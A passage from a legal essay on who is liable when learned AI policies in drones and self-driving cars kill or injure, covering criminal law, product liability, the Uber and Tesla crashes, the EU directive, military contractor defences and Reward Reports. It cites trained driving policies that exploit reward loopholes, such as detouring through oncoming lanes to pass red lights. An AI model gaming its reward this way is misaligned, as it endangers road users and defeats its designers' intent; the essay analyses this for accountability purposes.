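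A strike on 6 July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. A Russian drone with experimental AI guidance killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), the drone's operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without a link to the operators, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

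Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted when a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it, since international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets was itself likely a war crime. The two views are compatible because the first concerns deaths like these three, which nobody appears to have intended, and the second concerns somebody's choice of fuel tanks as a category of target. Moffett writes that developers trained the drones on data for this purpose, so the training may be evidence of that choice. A court would still have to decide whether the tanks were civilian property or a military target, and what the people who chose them knew.

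### Programmers as defendants

A prosecutor must also prove that the programmer caused the harm. The first step is to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test). Bo warns that some AI methods are so opaque that testing causation may be impossible. For a training choice, retraining could supply some of the missing evidence without anyone having to interpret the network.

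Suppose experts train five policies in a simulator with scenes of soldiers surrendering and five without such scenes, and only the five trained without them fire on people who surrender. If the scenes made no difference, the chance that all five that fire would be in that group would be 1 in 252. This result is strong evidence that leaving out the scenes caused the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the cause of a particular death, which may have had other causes, such as smoke in front of the camera.

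The but-for test also covers far too many people, including whoever supplied the graphics chips. Courts therefore limit it, often by asking whether the result was foreseeable. Bo adds a limit based on the programmer's job, holding programmers responsible for risks that they could understand and foresee and that fell within their "functional obligations". If a simulation left out surrenders, the engineer who designed the simulated soldiers would be responsible, but the engineer who modeled the wind would not.

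On this basis, Bo thinks that a programmer could be criminally responsible for harm caused by a badly designed algorithm, but generally not for harm caused by data that someone else labelled wrongly or by a pedestrian who unforeseeably slips into the road. Responsibility for harm caused by hacking depends on whether the programmer should have expected the attack and protected the system against it.

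Bo assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of data and unsupervised learning to owe a duty of care over them. This seems too generous to engineers who use reinforcement learning in simulators. Knox and colleagues published their checks for reward functions in 2021, and several teams have since described in detail the loopholes in their own training setups. An engineer who ignores this literature in 2026 would have trouble arguing that such problems were unforeseeable.

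War crimes raise two more problems for a prosecutor. The crime must be connected with an armed conflict, but the engineers may have finished the training years before the war began. Bo replies that engineers may also update software during a conflict, and that a programmer's control arguably continues until the weapon acts. It is also uncertain whose act the attack is, and Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike* examines whether a prohibited attack by an intelligent weapon can count as a human act at all. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has some experience with people who act through others. Courts could adapt the doctrines from those cases to people who act through machines.

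### Bo's exchange with Heller

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller (2023) considers these worries significantly overstated. Heller argues that machines only carry out targeting rules people have given them, so they don't decide to kill. If a reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or a soldier sincerely mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank, nobody has committed a crime. Heller would worry about an accountability gap for autonomous weapons only if it were larger than the existing one for human soldiers.

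In the 2025 reply, Bo agrees that the gap exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. Bo also rejects the comparison between machines and soldiers. People label the data, write the software and approve the targets, and the machine's output then influences what people do, so it is often impossible to say whose error it was. There is also no agreed error rate above which a weapon becomes unlawful. Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on foreseeable risk and on failures to supervise. At the time of the reply, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

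Heller has a point that critics often compare machines with soldiers who never make mistakes. But describing machines as carrying out people's rules fits learned policies poorly. If an engineer forgets to account for surrender in training, the drone may kill people who surrender even though the engineer never gave it a rule to do so.

The comparison with soldiers also fails because every copy of a policy has the same gap in its training. After a proper investigation of the first unlawful killing, the army and the manufacturer know that more will follow, so they can't plausibly plead ignorance about later killings. Investigators can also rerun the incident with the software, which they can't do with a soldier's memory.

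### Commanders

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable only if they had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes, knew or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so command responsibility is an important exception to the higher standard of fault for war crimes.

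Command responsibility may not fully close the accountability gap, although Bo notes that many people see it as a panacea. It makes commanders liable for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates. A drone is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so when it attacks unlawfully because it malfunctions, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. The rule does apply if a human operator knowingly sends the drone against people who have surrendered. It rarely extends to a contractor's engineers, because the commander doesn't control them.

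A commander who launches a drone to kill surrendering soldiers is also directly guilty, just like one who orders a rifleman to do it. Bo has separately studied people who fail to stop a weapon, the subject of the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*. An officer who watches an unlawful attack begin and could recall the drone is in a much worse legal position than one who lost contact an hour earlier.

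### A simulator without surrender

Suppose an engineer at an arms company builds a simulator for a ground-attack drone. The simulated soldiers shoot, hide or run away, but they never surrender, and the policy earns a point for each one it hits. In combat, the drone kills a group of soldiers who have dropped their rifles and raised their hands.

If nobody on the team had thought about surrender, the team was negligent. The rule against attacking people who surrender is one of the best-known rules of war, and many states have acknowledged that it is difficult to train machines to recognise surrender. Under Sparrow's argument, the team can be blamed for this kind of failure, but punishment is much less likely. The war crime of killing someone who has surrendered requires awareness of the facts that protected the victim, which the engineer lacked. Armed forces can discipline their own members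 for neglecting their duties, but this engineer works for a company.

Suppose a tester stages 50 surrenders before release and the drone fires in 40 of them. The tester warns the engineer, who releases the policy unchanged to meet a deadline. The engineer is reckless in the ordinary sense, and this conduct would support a manslaughter charge if the product were a car.

The law of war crimes is less clear. The tribunal accepted recklessness in relation to civilians, whereas Additional Protocol I requires knowledge that the victim was out of the fight. Before the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor could argue that the engineer knew such killings would happen "in the ordinary course of events", the Rome Statute's test for knowledge of a consequence. The 40 failures in 50 tests make that argument plausible, provided that enemy soldiers were bound to try to surrender to the drone sooner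 or later.

It is less plausible that an engineer knowingly caused a death when the system fails 1 time in 200, even though a long war could make at least one death almost certain. The head of a large building company can also be almost certain that some worker will die in the next twenty years, and nobody calls that intentional killing. The difference between the company head and a murderer depends partly on whether the risk was justified and what precautions people took. Those are questions about recklessness, so a court that required knowledge would probably acquit the engineer whose system had the lower failure rate.

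The engineer could also pass the warning on to the army. By Sparrow's reasoning, responsibility then shifts to whoever deploys the drone, but how much shifts should depend on how specific the warning is. An officer learns almost nothing from "may misidentify targets", whereas "fired in 40 of 50 staged surrenders" would let the army restrict the drone to targets such as unmanned radars. If the army sends it against infantry anyway, the army bears most of the blame, but an engineer who expected this and still supplied the drone bears some too.

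Prosecuting engineers also has drawbacks. The Asser Institute's *In or out of control* reports Bo's warning that too much emphasis on criminal law could hold back technology that might reduce deaths on the road and in war. Bo thinks that civil liability, state responsibility or the criminal responsibility of companies will often be more suitable.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was allegedly streaming television on a phone. Nobody has shown that Uber trained the software in a simulator, so the case is evidence about how the law treats design decisions in general.

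The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement and so failed to predict her path.

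Uber's engineers had also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had the software delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the danger. A car at 39 miles per hour travels about 17 metres in that time. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would only sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. Uber had switched off Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. The one-second delay was a trade-off between comfort and safety, much like a reward weight, and the missing pedestrian category was an omission like the missing surrender.

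After the crash, Uber replayed the sensor data through revised software and reported that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is fairly good evidence on the but-for test, although the replay tested several changes at once. The board still named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. Complacency was foreseeable, since people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and Uber had recently cut the staff in each test car from two to one.

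In March 2019, eight months before the board's final report, the prosecutor deciding whether to charge Uber announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but gave no detailed reasons. Two likely obstacles were causation and state of mind. Uber could have argued that an attentive driver would have stopped the car, and a prosecutor would have had to show that particular decisions at Uber fell grossly below a standard of care that hardly existed for self-driving cars in 2018.

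In August 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Bo regards the case as typical of a tendency to blame users instead of programmers. Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone, because watching the road was the driver's job and the board found that the driver had not done it. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the court imposed three years of supervised probation. No engineer or manager at Uber faced charges over the one-second delay or the missing pedestrians.

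## Civil liability for training choices

Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber on undisclosed terms less than two weeks after the crash, so no court ruled on the one-second braking delay in their case. Civil claims can challenge training choices more easily than prosecutions can, because the defendant is usually a company and nobody has to prove a guilty state of mind. But many civil claims, like this one, are settled for a payment without a public explanation.

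Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. American lawyers often explain it with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. A person should take a precaution if its burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

The company that halved the penalty for passing close to cyclists could have taken the precaution of keeping the old penalty until someone had tested the new one. The burden would have been a few more weeks of cars hesitating behind bicycles. The engineer's written warning would help to show that the company knew the probability of harm was not negligible.

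Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, however careful anyone was, so the argument is about what counts as a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked brake disc. A design defect is a flaw in the design, so every copy of the product has it.

A learned policy can blur the distinction between manufacturing and design defects. If a car is meant to stop at red lights but learns to drive around them, it departs from its intended design, and the victim could claim a manufacturing defect, which is usually easier to prove. But courts normally look for a unit that differs from the others, and every car with the same policy has the same flaw, so they would probably call it a design defect.

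### The red-light loophole as a design defect

The usual American test for a design defect comes from the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow. Under it, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Many states require the victim to prove such an alternative. Courts in other states, including Florida, ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and treat an alternative design as helpful evidence.

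Suppose a company sells cars with the Tartu policy, and one of them passes a red light by driving through the oncoming lane and hits a motorcyclist. The obvious alternative is a penalty line across the whole road that counts only cars heading into the junction. Cars leaving the junction cross the same stretch of road, often while the light is red for approaching traffic, and would otherwise lose points for a lawful turn. The extra penalty that Sisask and colleagues suggest, for driving through a junction on red, would need a similar exception for cars that entered before the light changed. They report no test of either remedy, so the effect on the rest of the car's driving is unknown.

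The direct cost of retraining would be small. Retraining a network of that size takes up to ten days on one graphics processor, which would cost up to $1,200 at an assumed rental price of $5 an hour. A manufacturer's network would be larger, and testing the new policy would probably cost more than training it.

The closest measurement of side effects is in *DriveZero* (2026), which added a red-light penalty to a policy that could already observe the lights. The violation rate, excluding scenes where the recorded human driver also broke the rule, fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but all six benchmark scores fell too. The benchmark, nuPlan, does not count red-light violations, so some of the lost points may reflect time spent waiting at lights. A manufacturer could hardly call that waiting a drawback of the safer design, since the law requires it.

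More than half of the violations remained. The motorcyclist's expert might therefore do better to propose a separate check that stops the car from entering a junction on red, whatever the policy has learned. Such a check requires no retraining, and the expert could propose it without seeing the reward function.

The expert could also point to other developers' practices. In Wu and colleagues' simulator, cars lose points for driving against the direction of their lane, and developers can set the simulator to stop or remove a car that breaks a rule. These features show that alternatives were available in 2026, but they might not have closed this loophole.

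The motorcyclist must also show that the alternative would have prevented the crash. The manufacturer could reply that the reward can't be to blame, because Gigaflow's cars hardly ever ran red lights under a very similar one. That reply is weak if the company's own cars take the detour and stop taking it after retraining with the gap closed, but the motorcyclist can't make that comparison without the company's simulator.

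Testing a car before sale can weaken the manufacturer's legal position. If a manufacturer found the detours in recordings, as the Tartu team did, and sold the car anyway, its knowledge of the danger would support a negligence claim and perhaps punitive damages. If it hadn't watched any recordings, it would have to explain why.

### A setting that trades speed against caution

The loophole is an easy case because nobody wants a car to drive around a red light, but a deployment setting is harder to judge. A company that used reward conditioning, as Rowe and colleagues did, could choose reward weights that make its cars somewhat quicker and somewhat less careful. An alternative design exists, because changing a few of those weights can make the same network drive more cautiously. The dispute would be about whether the company should have changed them.

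Suppose the faster setting causes one additional serious injury per 100 million kilometres, and the average trip is 10 kilometres. That is one injury per 10 million trips. If a court values the injury at $2 million and passengers' time at $20 an hour, the two settings are equally good when the faster one saves t seconds per trip:

10,000,000 × (t / 3,600) × $20 = $2,000,000, so t = 36 seconds

On these figures, the faster setting is reasonable only if it saves more than 36 seconds a trip. The result depends heavily on the value assigned to an injury, which engineers are not specially qualified to set. The formula also adds up gains and losses that belong to different people. The passengers save time, but the injured person may be a cyclist who gained nothing.

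The victim would also have to prove that the careful setting is safer, and it may not be. The cautious driver that Distelzweig and colleagues tested caused no fewer collisions than their normal one. A still more careful setting also nearly always exists, the extreme being a car that never moves, so the existence of a safer setting can't by itself make the chosen one defective.

A company that calculates in writing how much weight to give a cyclist's injury relative to other outcomes creates a document that a plaintiff's lawyer can use against it. Many juries would dislike the calculation, even if it was careful and the result defensible. A company that never does the calculation still makes the same kind of trade-off, but leaves less written evidence to attack. This gives companies an incentive to avoid the calculation, which a court could reduce by treating a serious written comparison as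 evidence of reasonable care.

### The revised EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date moved one day earlier by a correction published in May 2026. Member states must write it into their own law. A car that went on sale earlier stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product. An update that makes a car pass closer to cyclists than the manufacturer's risk assessment foresaw might be such a change.

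The directive treats software as a product. Under its explanatory recitals, as published by the Council of the European Union, AI systems are software, but information and "the mere source code of software" are not products. A trained policy is therefore a product, but a reward function on its own probably isn't. The training simulator isn't part of the car either, so its developer may not be liable as a component maker. The car's manufacturer is liable for the policy in both cases, and if another company supplied the policy, the victim can sue that company too.

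A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The victim doesn't have to propose an alternative design. The recitals add that people may expect software designers to prevent hazardous behaviour, and that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm. That passage mainly concerns products that keep learning after sale, but it would be odd to treat a policy more leniently because it learned the behaviour before sale.

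A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so a car maker couldn't escape liability by stating in the manual that the car may drive around red lights. But a manufacturer that corrects that behavior in its next version doesn't admit by doing so that the earlier version was defective.

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive provides several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer may rebut. A court presumes a defect if:

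- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

A car that drives into oncoming traffic to get past a red light would arguably meet the last condition. Even if it didn't, a court must presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals list machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the victim wouldn't have to explain how the network works.

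The directive exempts a manufacturer if complying with the law caused the defect, but official approval alone is not a defence. A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, so published research on reward loopholes would count against a manufacturer even if none of its engineers had read it.

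The directive covers only products supplied or used commercially. A university's experimental car may fall outside it, and a pedestrian hit by that car would then rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to help with fault-based claims but later withdrew it. In an interview with Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for new legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

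### Whether training files must be disclosed

Under the EU directive, a victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but the order must be necessary and proportionate. In the motorcyclist's case, the order could reasonably cover the red-light part of the reward function, the simulator's definition of a stop line, the log of changes to either, and the results of tests at junctions. A demand for the whole simulator and every training run would probably fail, because the recitals warn against non-specific searches.

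A company can't refuse to disclose evidence simply because its reward function is a trade secret. The court can restrict who sees the documents or attends the hearing, and it can order the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. It can also require the company to compile new documents from existing evidence, such as a table of every change to the red-light penalty. A victim probably couldn't use the directive to make the company train five new policies to settle what caused the crash, because that would go well beyond compiling existing evidence.

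The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A car maker that bought a finished policy may never have had the training files, so the victim may need to sue the supplier as well. A company may also have deleted the files. The EU approval rules require manufacturers to keep the simulators that supplied test evidence but not the ones used for training, so a company could delete a training simulator and later say truthfully that it has nothing to disclose. A duty to keep the training files for ten years, after which claims under the directive normally expire, would prohibit such deletion.

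American courts have long allowed broad disclosure before trial, but disputes over company records can still be bitter. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes a family who asked a Florida court to end the case in their favour because, they said, Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests. Those tests were physical, but a company could refuse to hand over a reward function in the same way. The family knew that such tests exist, but a victim who has never heard of reward functions would not know to ask for one.

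### Insurers and passengers in Britain

British law lets victims receive compensation without anyone examining how the vehicle was trained. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person, who doesn't have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as the manufacturer.

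The Act also protects the person in the vehicle. Under ordinary motor insurance, a driver who causes a crash usually can't claim from the liability insurer for their own injuries, but the owner of a self-driving car can, because the car was driving. The insurer may pay less, or nothing, if the injured person was partly to blame, for instance by switching on self-driving where it wasn't appropriate. It can also exclude or limit its liability to an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update. Once the rules in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are in force, the person in the driving seat will also generally not be guilty of an offence that results from how the car drives itself.

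The insurer is now the party that needs the training files. An insurer has lawyers and engineers and sees many crashes, so it could notice that one company's cars keep hitting motorcyclists at red lights. It could also demand information about training before agreeing to insure a model. But its claim against the manufacturer rests on older British law, which has no equivalent of the new EU presumptions, and it is uncertain whether software alone counts as a product under that law. If recovery is difficult, insurers may raise premiums instead, which would pass the cost of the manufacturer's training choices on to car owners.

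### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest recent American verdict on automated driving concerned a driver assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car crossed a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

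In August 2025, a jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal still appears to be pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

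The $42.6 million in compensation is only Tesla's share of about $129 million in losses, because the jury blamed McGee for the rest. Under the EU directive, the fault of a third party doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A European manufacturer in the same position could have to pay the full $129 million and then try to recover part of it from the driver, though it would be unlikely to face punitive damages close to Tesla's.

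Several groups want the appeals court to reverse the judgment. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to limit the punitive award to three times the compensation if it upholds liability, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

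Another objection matters more for training choices. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a coalition of business groups has asked the court to reject a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The objection has some merit, since a manufacturer shouldn't have to copy every experimental safety device. But it is hard to establish whether a feature is standard when companies keep their training settings secret. If the court accepted the argument broadly, the motorcyclist might have to show that other manufacturers penalise the detour around a red light.

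The published accounts of the case concern the driver and Autopilot, not reward functions or simulated training, so the case is weak evidence of how a jury would judge the choice of a penalty weight. But it shows that a jury may hold a company partly liable for its software even when a human driver was plainly careless.

### A computer driver and a careful human

Design-defect cases are expensive because both sides need experts. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have proposed a simpler approach that treats the automated system as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same care as a human driver. Under this approach, if a careful human would have stopped at the light and the car didn't, the car was negligent and the manufacturer pays. A court can decide this without anyone examining the settings file or proposing an alternative design.

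This would work well for the red-light detour, since any jury knows that a careful driver doesn't do that. It would also settle some cases about deployment settings. A company couldn't defend squeezing past a cyclist by arguing that its cars save the average passenger 40 seconds, because a careful driver wouldn't do that to save 40 seconds.

Manufacturers could object that the standard penalizes them for cars that are safer overall but make a few mistakes no human would make. If such cars halve the number of deaths, making their manufacturers pay for the remaining ones might delay their introduction. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, has argued for replacing strict liability with negligence where machines are safer than people, so that manufacturers have a reason to automate. But a human driver with thirty years of safe driving still has to pay for the one crash they cause carelessly. A manufacturer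 whose cars crash half as often should pay less in total than human drivers do.

The human-driver standard is less helpful where people and machines have different abilities. A car with sensors all around it may detect a child that no human driver could have seen. If it hits the child because its training gave little weight to small moving objects, the car would still meet the standard. Victims should therefore be able to bring an ordinary design-defect claim as well.

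### Military contractors and the Boyle defence

People injured by weapons have far fewer options. Under state immunity, the courts of one country normally can't judge another country's sovereign acts, such as combat. Governments also limit claims in their own courts. The United States lets people sue it for many kinds of negligence, but not for discretionary policy decisions or for the wartime combat activities of its forces. A victim may therefore try to sue the company that trained the weapon.

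American contractors have a defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.*, decided in 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and the pilot's father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court held that state law can't make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
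2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The U.S. Supreme Court restated these conditions in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Winston Hencely, a soldier, was badly injured by a suicide bomber who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor at a base in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had supervised the bomber poorly. A lower court dismissed Hencely's claim because it arose from combat activities, but the Supreme Court let it proceed by six votes to three, holding that contractors can't use this defence for conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised.

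The court repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer must still follow state safety law when deciding how to build it. A drone contract that specifies only how well the drone must fight looks much more like the air conditioner than the escape hatch. Published accounts of the AlphaDogfight Trials suggest that engineers may choose the reward weights without official approval, in which case the contractor would have no precise specification to rely on.

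| What the government approved | Would the defence cover a harmful training choice? |
|---|---|
| A requirement to win dogfights | Generally not, because it leaves the training to the contractor |
| A limit of one approach within 500 feet per 1,000 engagements | Uncertain, because the government accepted a rate of near misses but did not choose how to achieve it |
| The reward weights and the contents of the simulator | Probably, if officials really reviewed them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of |

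A contractor could be liable for a dangerous weight it chose alone, but might not be if an official had signed off on the same weight. Approval makes someone in government answerable for the decision, but it may leave the injured person with nobody to sue. The possible protection from liability also gives contractors a reason to submit hundreds of coefficients to officers who can't predict their effects. At least one federal appeals court has held that a rubber stamp doesn't count as approval, which should discourage this somewhat.

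The other conditions fit trained machines badly too. Two training runs with the same approved weights can produce different policies, and both would conform to a specification that listed only the weights. A contractor only has to warn about dangers it knows of, so a company that tests less has less to disclose. A government could avoid both problems by approving the weights together with limits on behaviour and a list of tests the contractor must run. The defence would then fail if the finished policy broke the limits.

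After the decision, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence contractors would reconsider their risks and prices. According to the law firm Freshfields, the dissenting justices feared that such lawsuits would expose classified material and force commanders to testify about sensitive decisions. The reward function of a drone in service would almost certainly be classified. A court that couldn't examine it might have to dismiss a valid claim, even if the contractor had no *Boyle* defence.

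### War torts and the "killer pays" principle

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argues that states should compensate civilians for "war torts". She first proposed this in 2016 for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, which might otherwise go unpunished because nobody intended them. In 2022, she extended the idea to all civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks. A family could then receive compensation without proving that a programmer or commander was at fault.

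In *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Mauri (2024) makes a narrower proposal called "killer pays", modelled on the rule that polluters pay. Mauri argues that a state breaks the relevant rules of war only if someone acting for it was at least careless. If a properly tested drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and nobody could reasonably have prevented it, the state has done nothing unlawful and owes nothing. States sometimes pay anyway without admitting liability, as the United States has often done, but victims have no right to these payments.

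Under Mauri's proposed treaty, existing rules would still apply when a state was at fault, for example because it hadn't tested a weapon properly. A second rule would make the state pay for mistakes that were nobody's fault. Victims could apply directly to a claims commission, or states could give them a remedy in national courts.

The model is a 1972 treaty that makes a state launching a space object pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault, because the people below took no part in the dangerous activity. Civilians near a battlefield are in much the same position. The precedent is less encouraging in practice. In its best-known case, after a Soviet satellite came down in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid half of what Canada had claimed, without expressly accepting liability under the treaty. The treaty has hardly been used since, and private victims can't bring claims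 under it themselves.

The most obvious objection is that the states building autonomous weapons would refuse to sign, which Mauri accepts as a serious problem. Another is that rich states might treat compensation as the price of careless attacks. Mauri answers that the duty to take precautions would remain, so a state that skipped its tests would still have broken the law. That answer depends on whether anyone can find out that the state skipped them.

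Mauri's treaty could also distort the choice of weapons. If a state had to pay for an innocent mistake by a drone but not for the same mistake by a pilot, it might send the pilot even where the drone would kill fewer civilians. Crootof's later proposal avoids this because it covers every weapon, but it would cost states much more, and they would probably be even less willing to accept it.

Both proposals would let victims bring claims without access to the training files. A family whose bus was hit, for example, would not have to show that the simulator contained no buses. The state would have a financial reason to investigate the training, because it would pay again each time a drone with the same policy made the same mistake. It could also demand the files from the contractor. Whether it told the family what it found would depend on the treaty. Mauri's claims commission would be well placed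 to require an explanation as well as a payment, but a state could still refuse to reveal how an active weapon chooses its targets.

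## Proposals for public oversight

Courts and claims commissions usually examine a training choice only after it has hurt somebody. Several proposals would let outsiders examine it earlier, but they often mix aims that are better kept separate. In the earlier example, an engineer halved the penalty for passing close to cyclists. Requiring the company to publish the change would let cyclists find out about it. A mandatory test by an outside inspector would check whether the retrained cars were safe. Giving a cycling group the right to object and receive a reasoned answer would let the people at risk contest the change. A legal minimum passing distance would take the decision away from the company.

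| Aim | Main proposals | Weakness if adopted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Making choices known | Reward Reports, logs of training changes, incident reports | Nobody has to act on the information |
| Having choices checked | Independent audits, confidential review by cleared inspectors | Inspectors may apply a standard that the public never agreed to |
| Letting affected people contest choices | Consultation, complaints, a right to demand an audit | The company can listen and carry on |
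| Reserving choices for public authority | Limits set by legislators, regulators or senior officers | The authority may not know which choices exist |

### Reward Reports

The most detailed proposal for making choices known is the Reward Report, a document that records what a learning system optimises, why its designers chose that, and what they have changed since. Gilbert and colleagues introduced the idea in their white paper, and Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a template with six sections:

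1. System details: who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact.
2. Optimisation intent: the goal in plain words, the measures in the reward, the measures that designers monitor but leave out of it, and known cases of reward hacking.
3. Institutional interface: whose interests the system affects and how those people can contest what it does.
4. Implementation: how the team set and scaled the reward terms, what the system observes, and which "engineering tricks" had a surprisingly large effect.
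5. Evaluation: how the team tested the system and how far the results apply outside the simulator.
6. System maintenance: when the team will revisit the report, which events require an earlier update, and a changelog.

Lockheed Martin's tenfold increase in aircraft health during training would belong under engineering tricks. The white paper also proposes that designers list the rewards they considered and rejected, which would help anyone trying to prove that a safer design was available.

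The changelog is the report's main difference from a model card, the usual one-off description of a finished model. A team updates the report on a fixed schedule and after certain events, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or a named group using its right to demand an audit.

The template's traffic example is an invented deployment of a real research project. A central controller advises self-driving cars near a Californian motorway exit on their lane and speed, to prevent stop-and-go traffic. Its reward is:

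r(t) = v_des − |v_des − v(t)| − α · Σ max(h_max − hᵢ(t), 0)

Here v(t) is the speed of the traffic, v_des is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and hᵢ(t) is the gap in seconds between car i and the vehicle ahead. A gap shorter than h_max, one second, incurs a penalty with weight α = 0.1. The formula has no term for different kinds of vehicle. In the story, officials notice in April 2021 that the controller holds up diesel vehicles. They start counting these vehicles but do not change the reward. Ten weeks later, residents of a neighbouring city complain about diesel traffic in their streets. The officials trace the cause through the changelog and set up a task force.

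The story illustrates a changelog's purpose well, but it isn't evidence that real officials would read one. It is also inconsistent about which version of the report first recorded the diesel problem, giving version 0.3 in one section and version 0.4 in the changelog. If the format's inventors can make this mistake in their own example, a busy company will need somebody to check its entries.

### A receipt for the designers' choices

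Gilbert and colleagues call the report a "design receipt" that injured people could use in litigation, mainly to show what a company could have foreseen. They imagine a fleet of cars that learns to game the traffic signals in a residential area. The designers may be at fault if they left this behaviour out of the report. The city's planners may be at fault if the designers disclosed it and the city allowed the fleet anyway, and the fleet's managers may be at fault if they hid the report from the city. A court can order disclosure of the training files even without a report, but the victim's lawyer could use one to identify which files to request.

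The prospect of a lawsuit also discourages companies from making candid entries in the report, just as it discourages them from writing down calculations about injuries. A compulsory report would reduce this problem because a missing entry would also count against the company.

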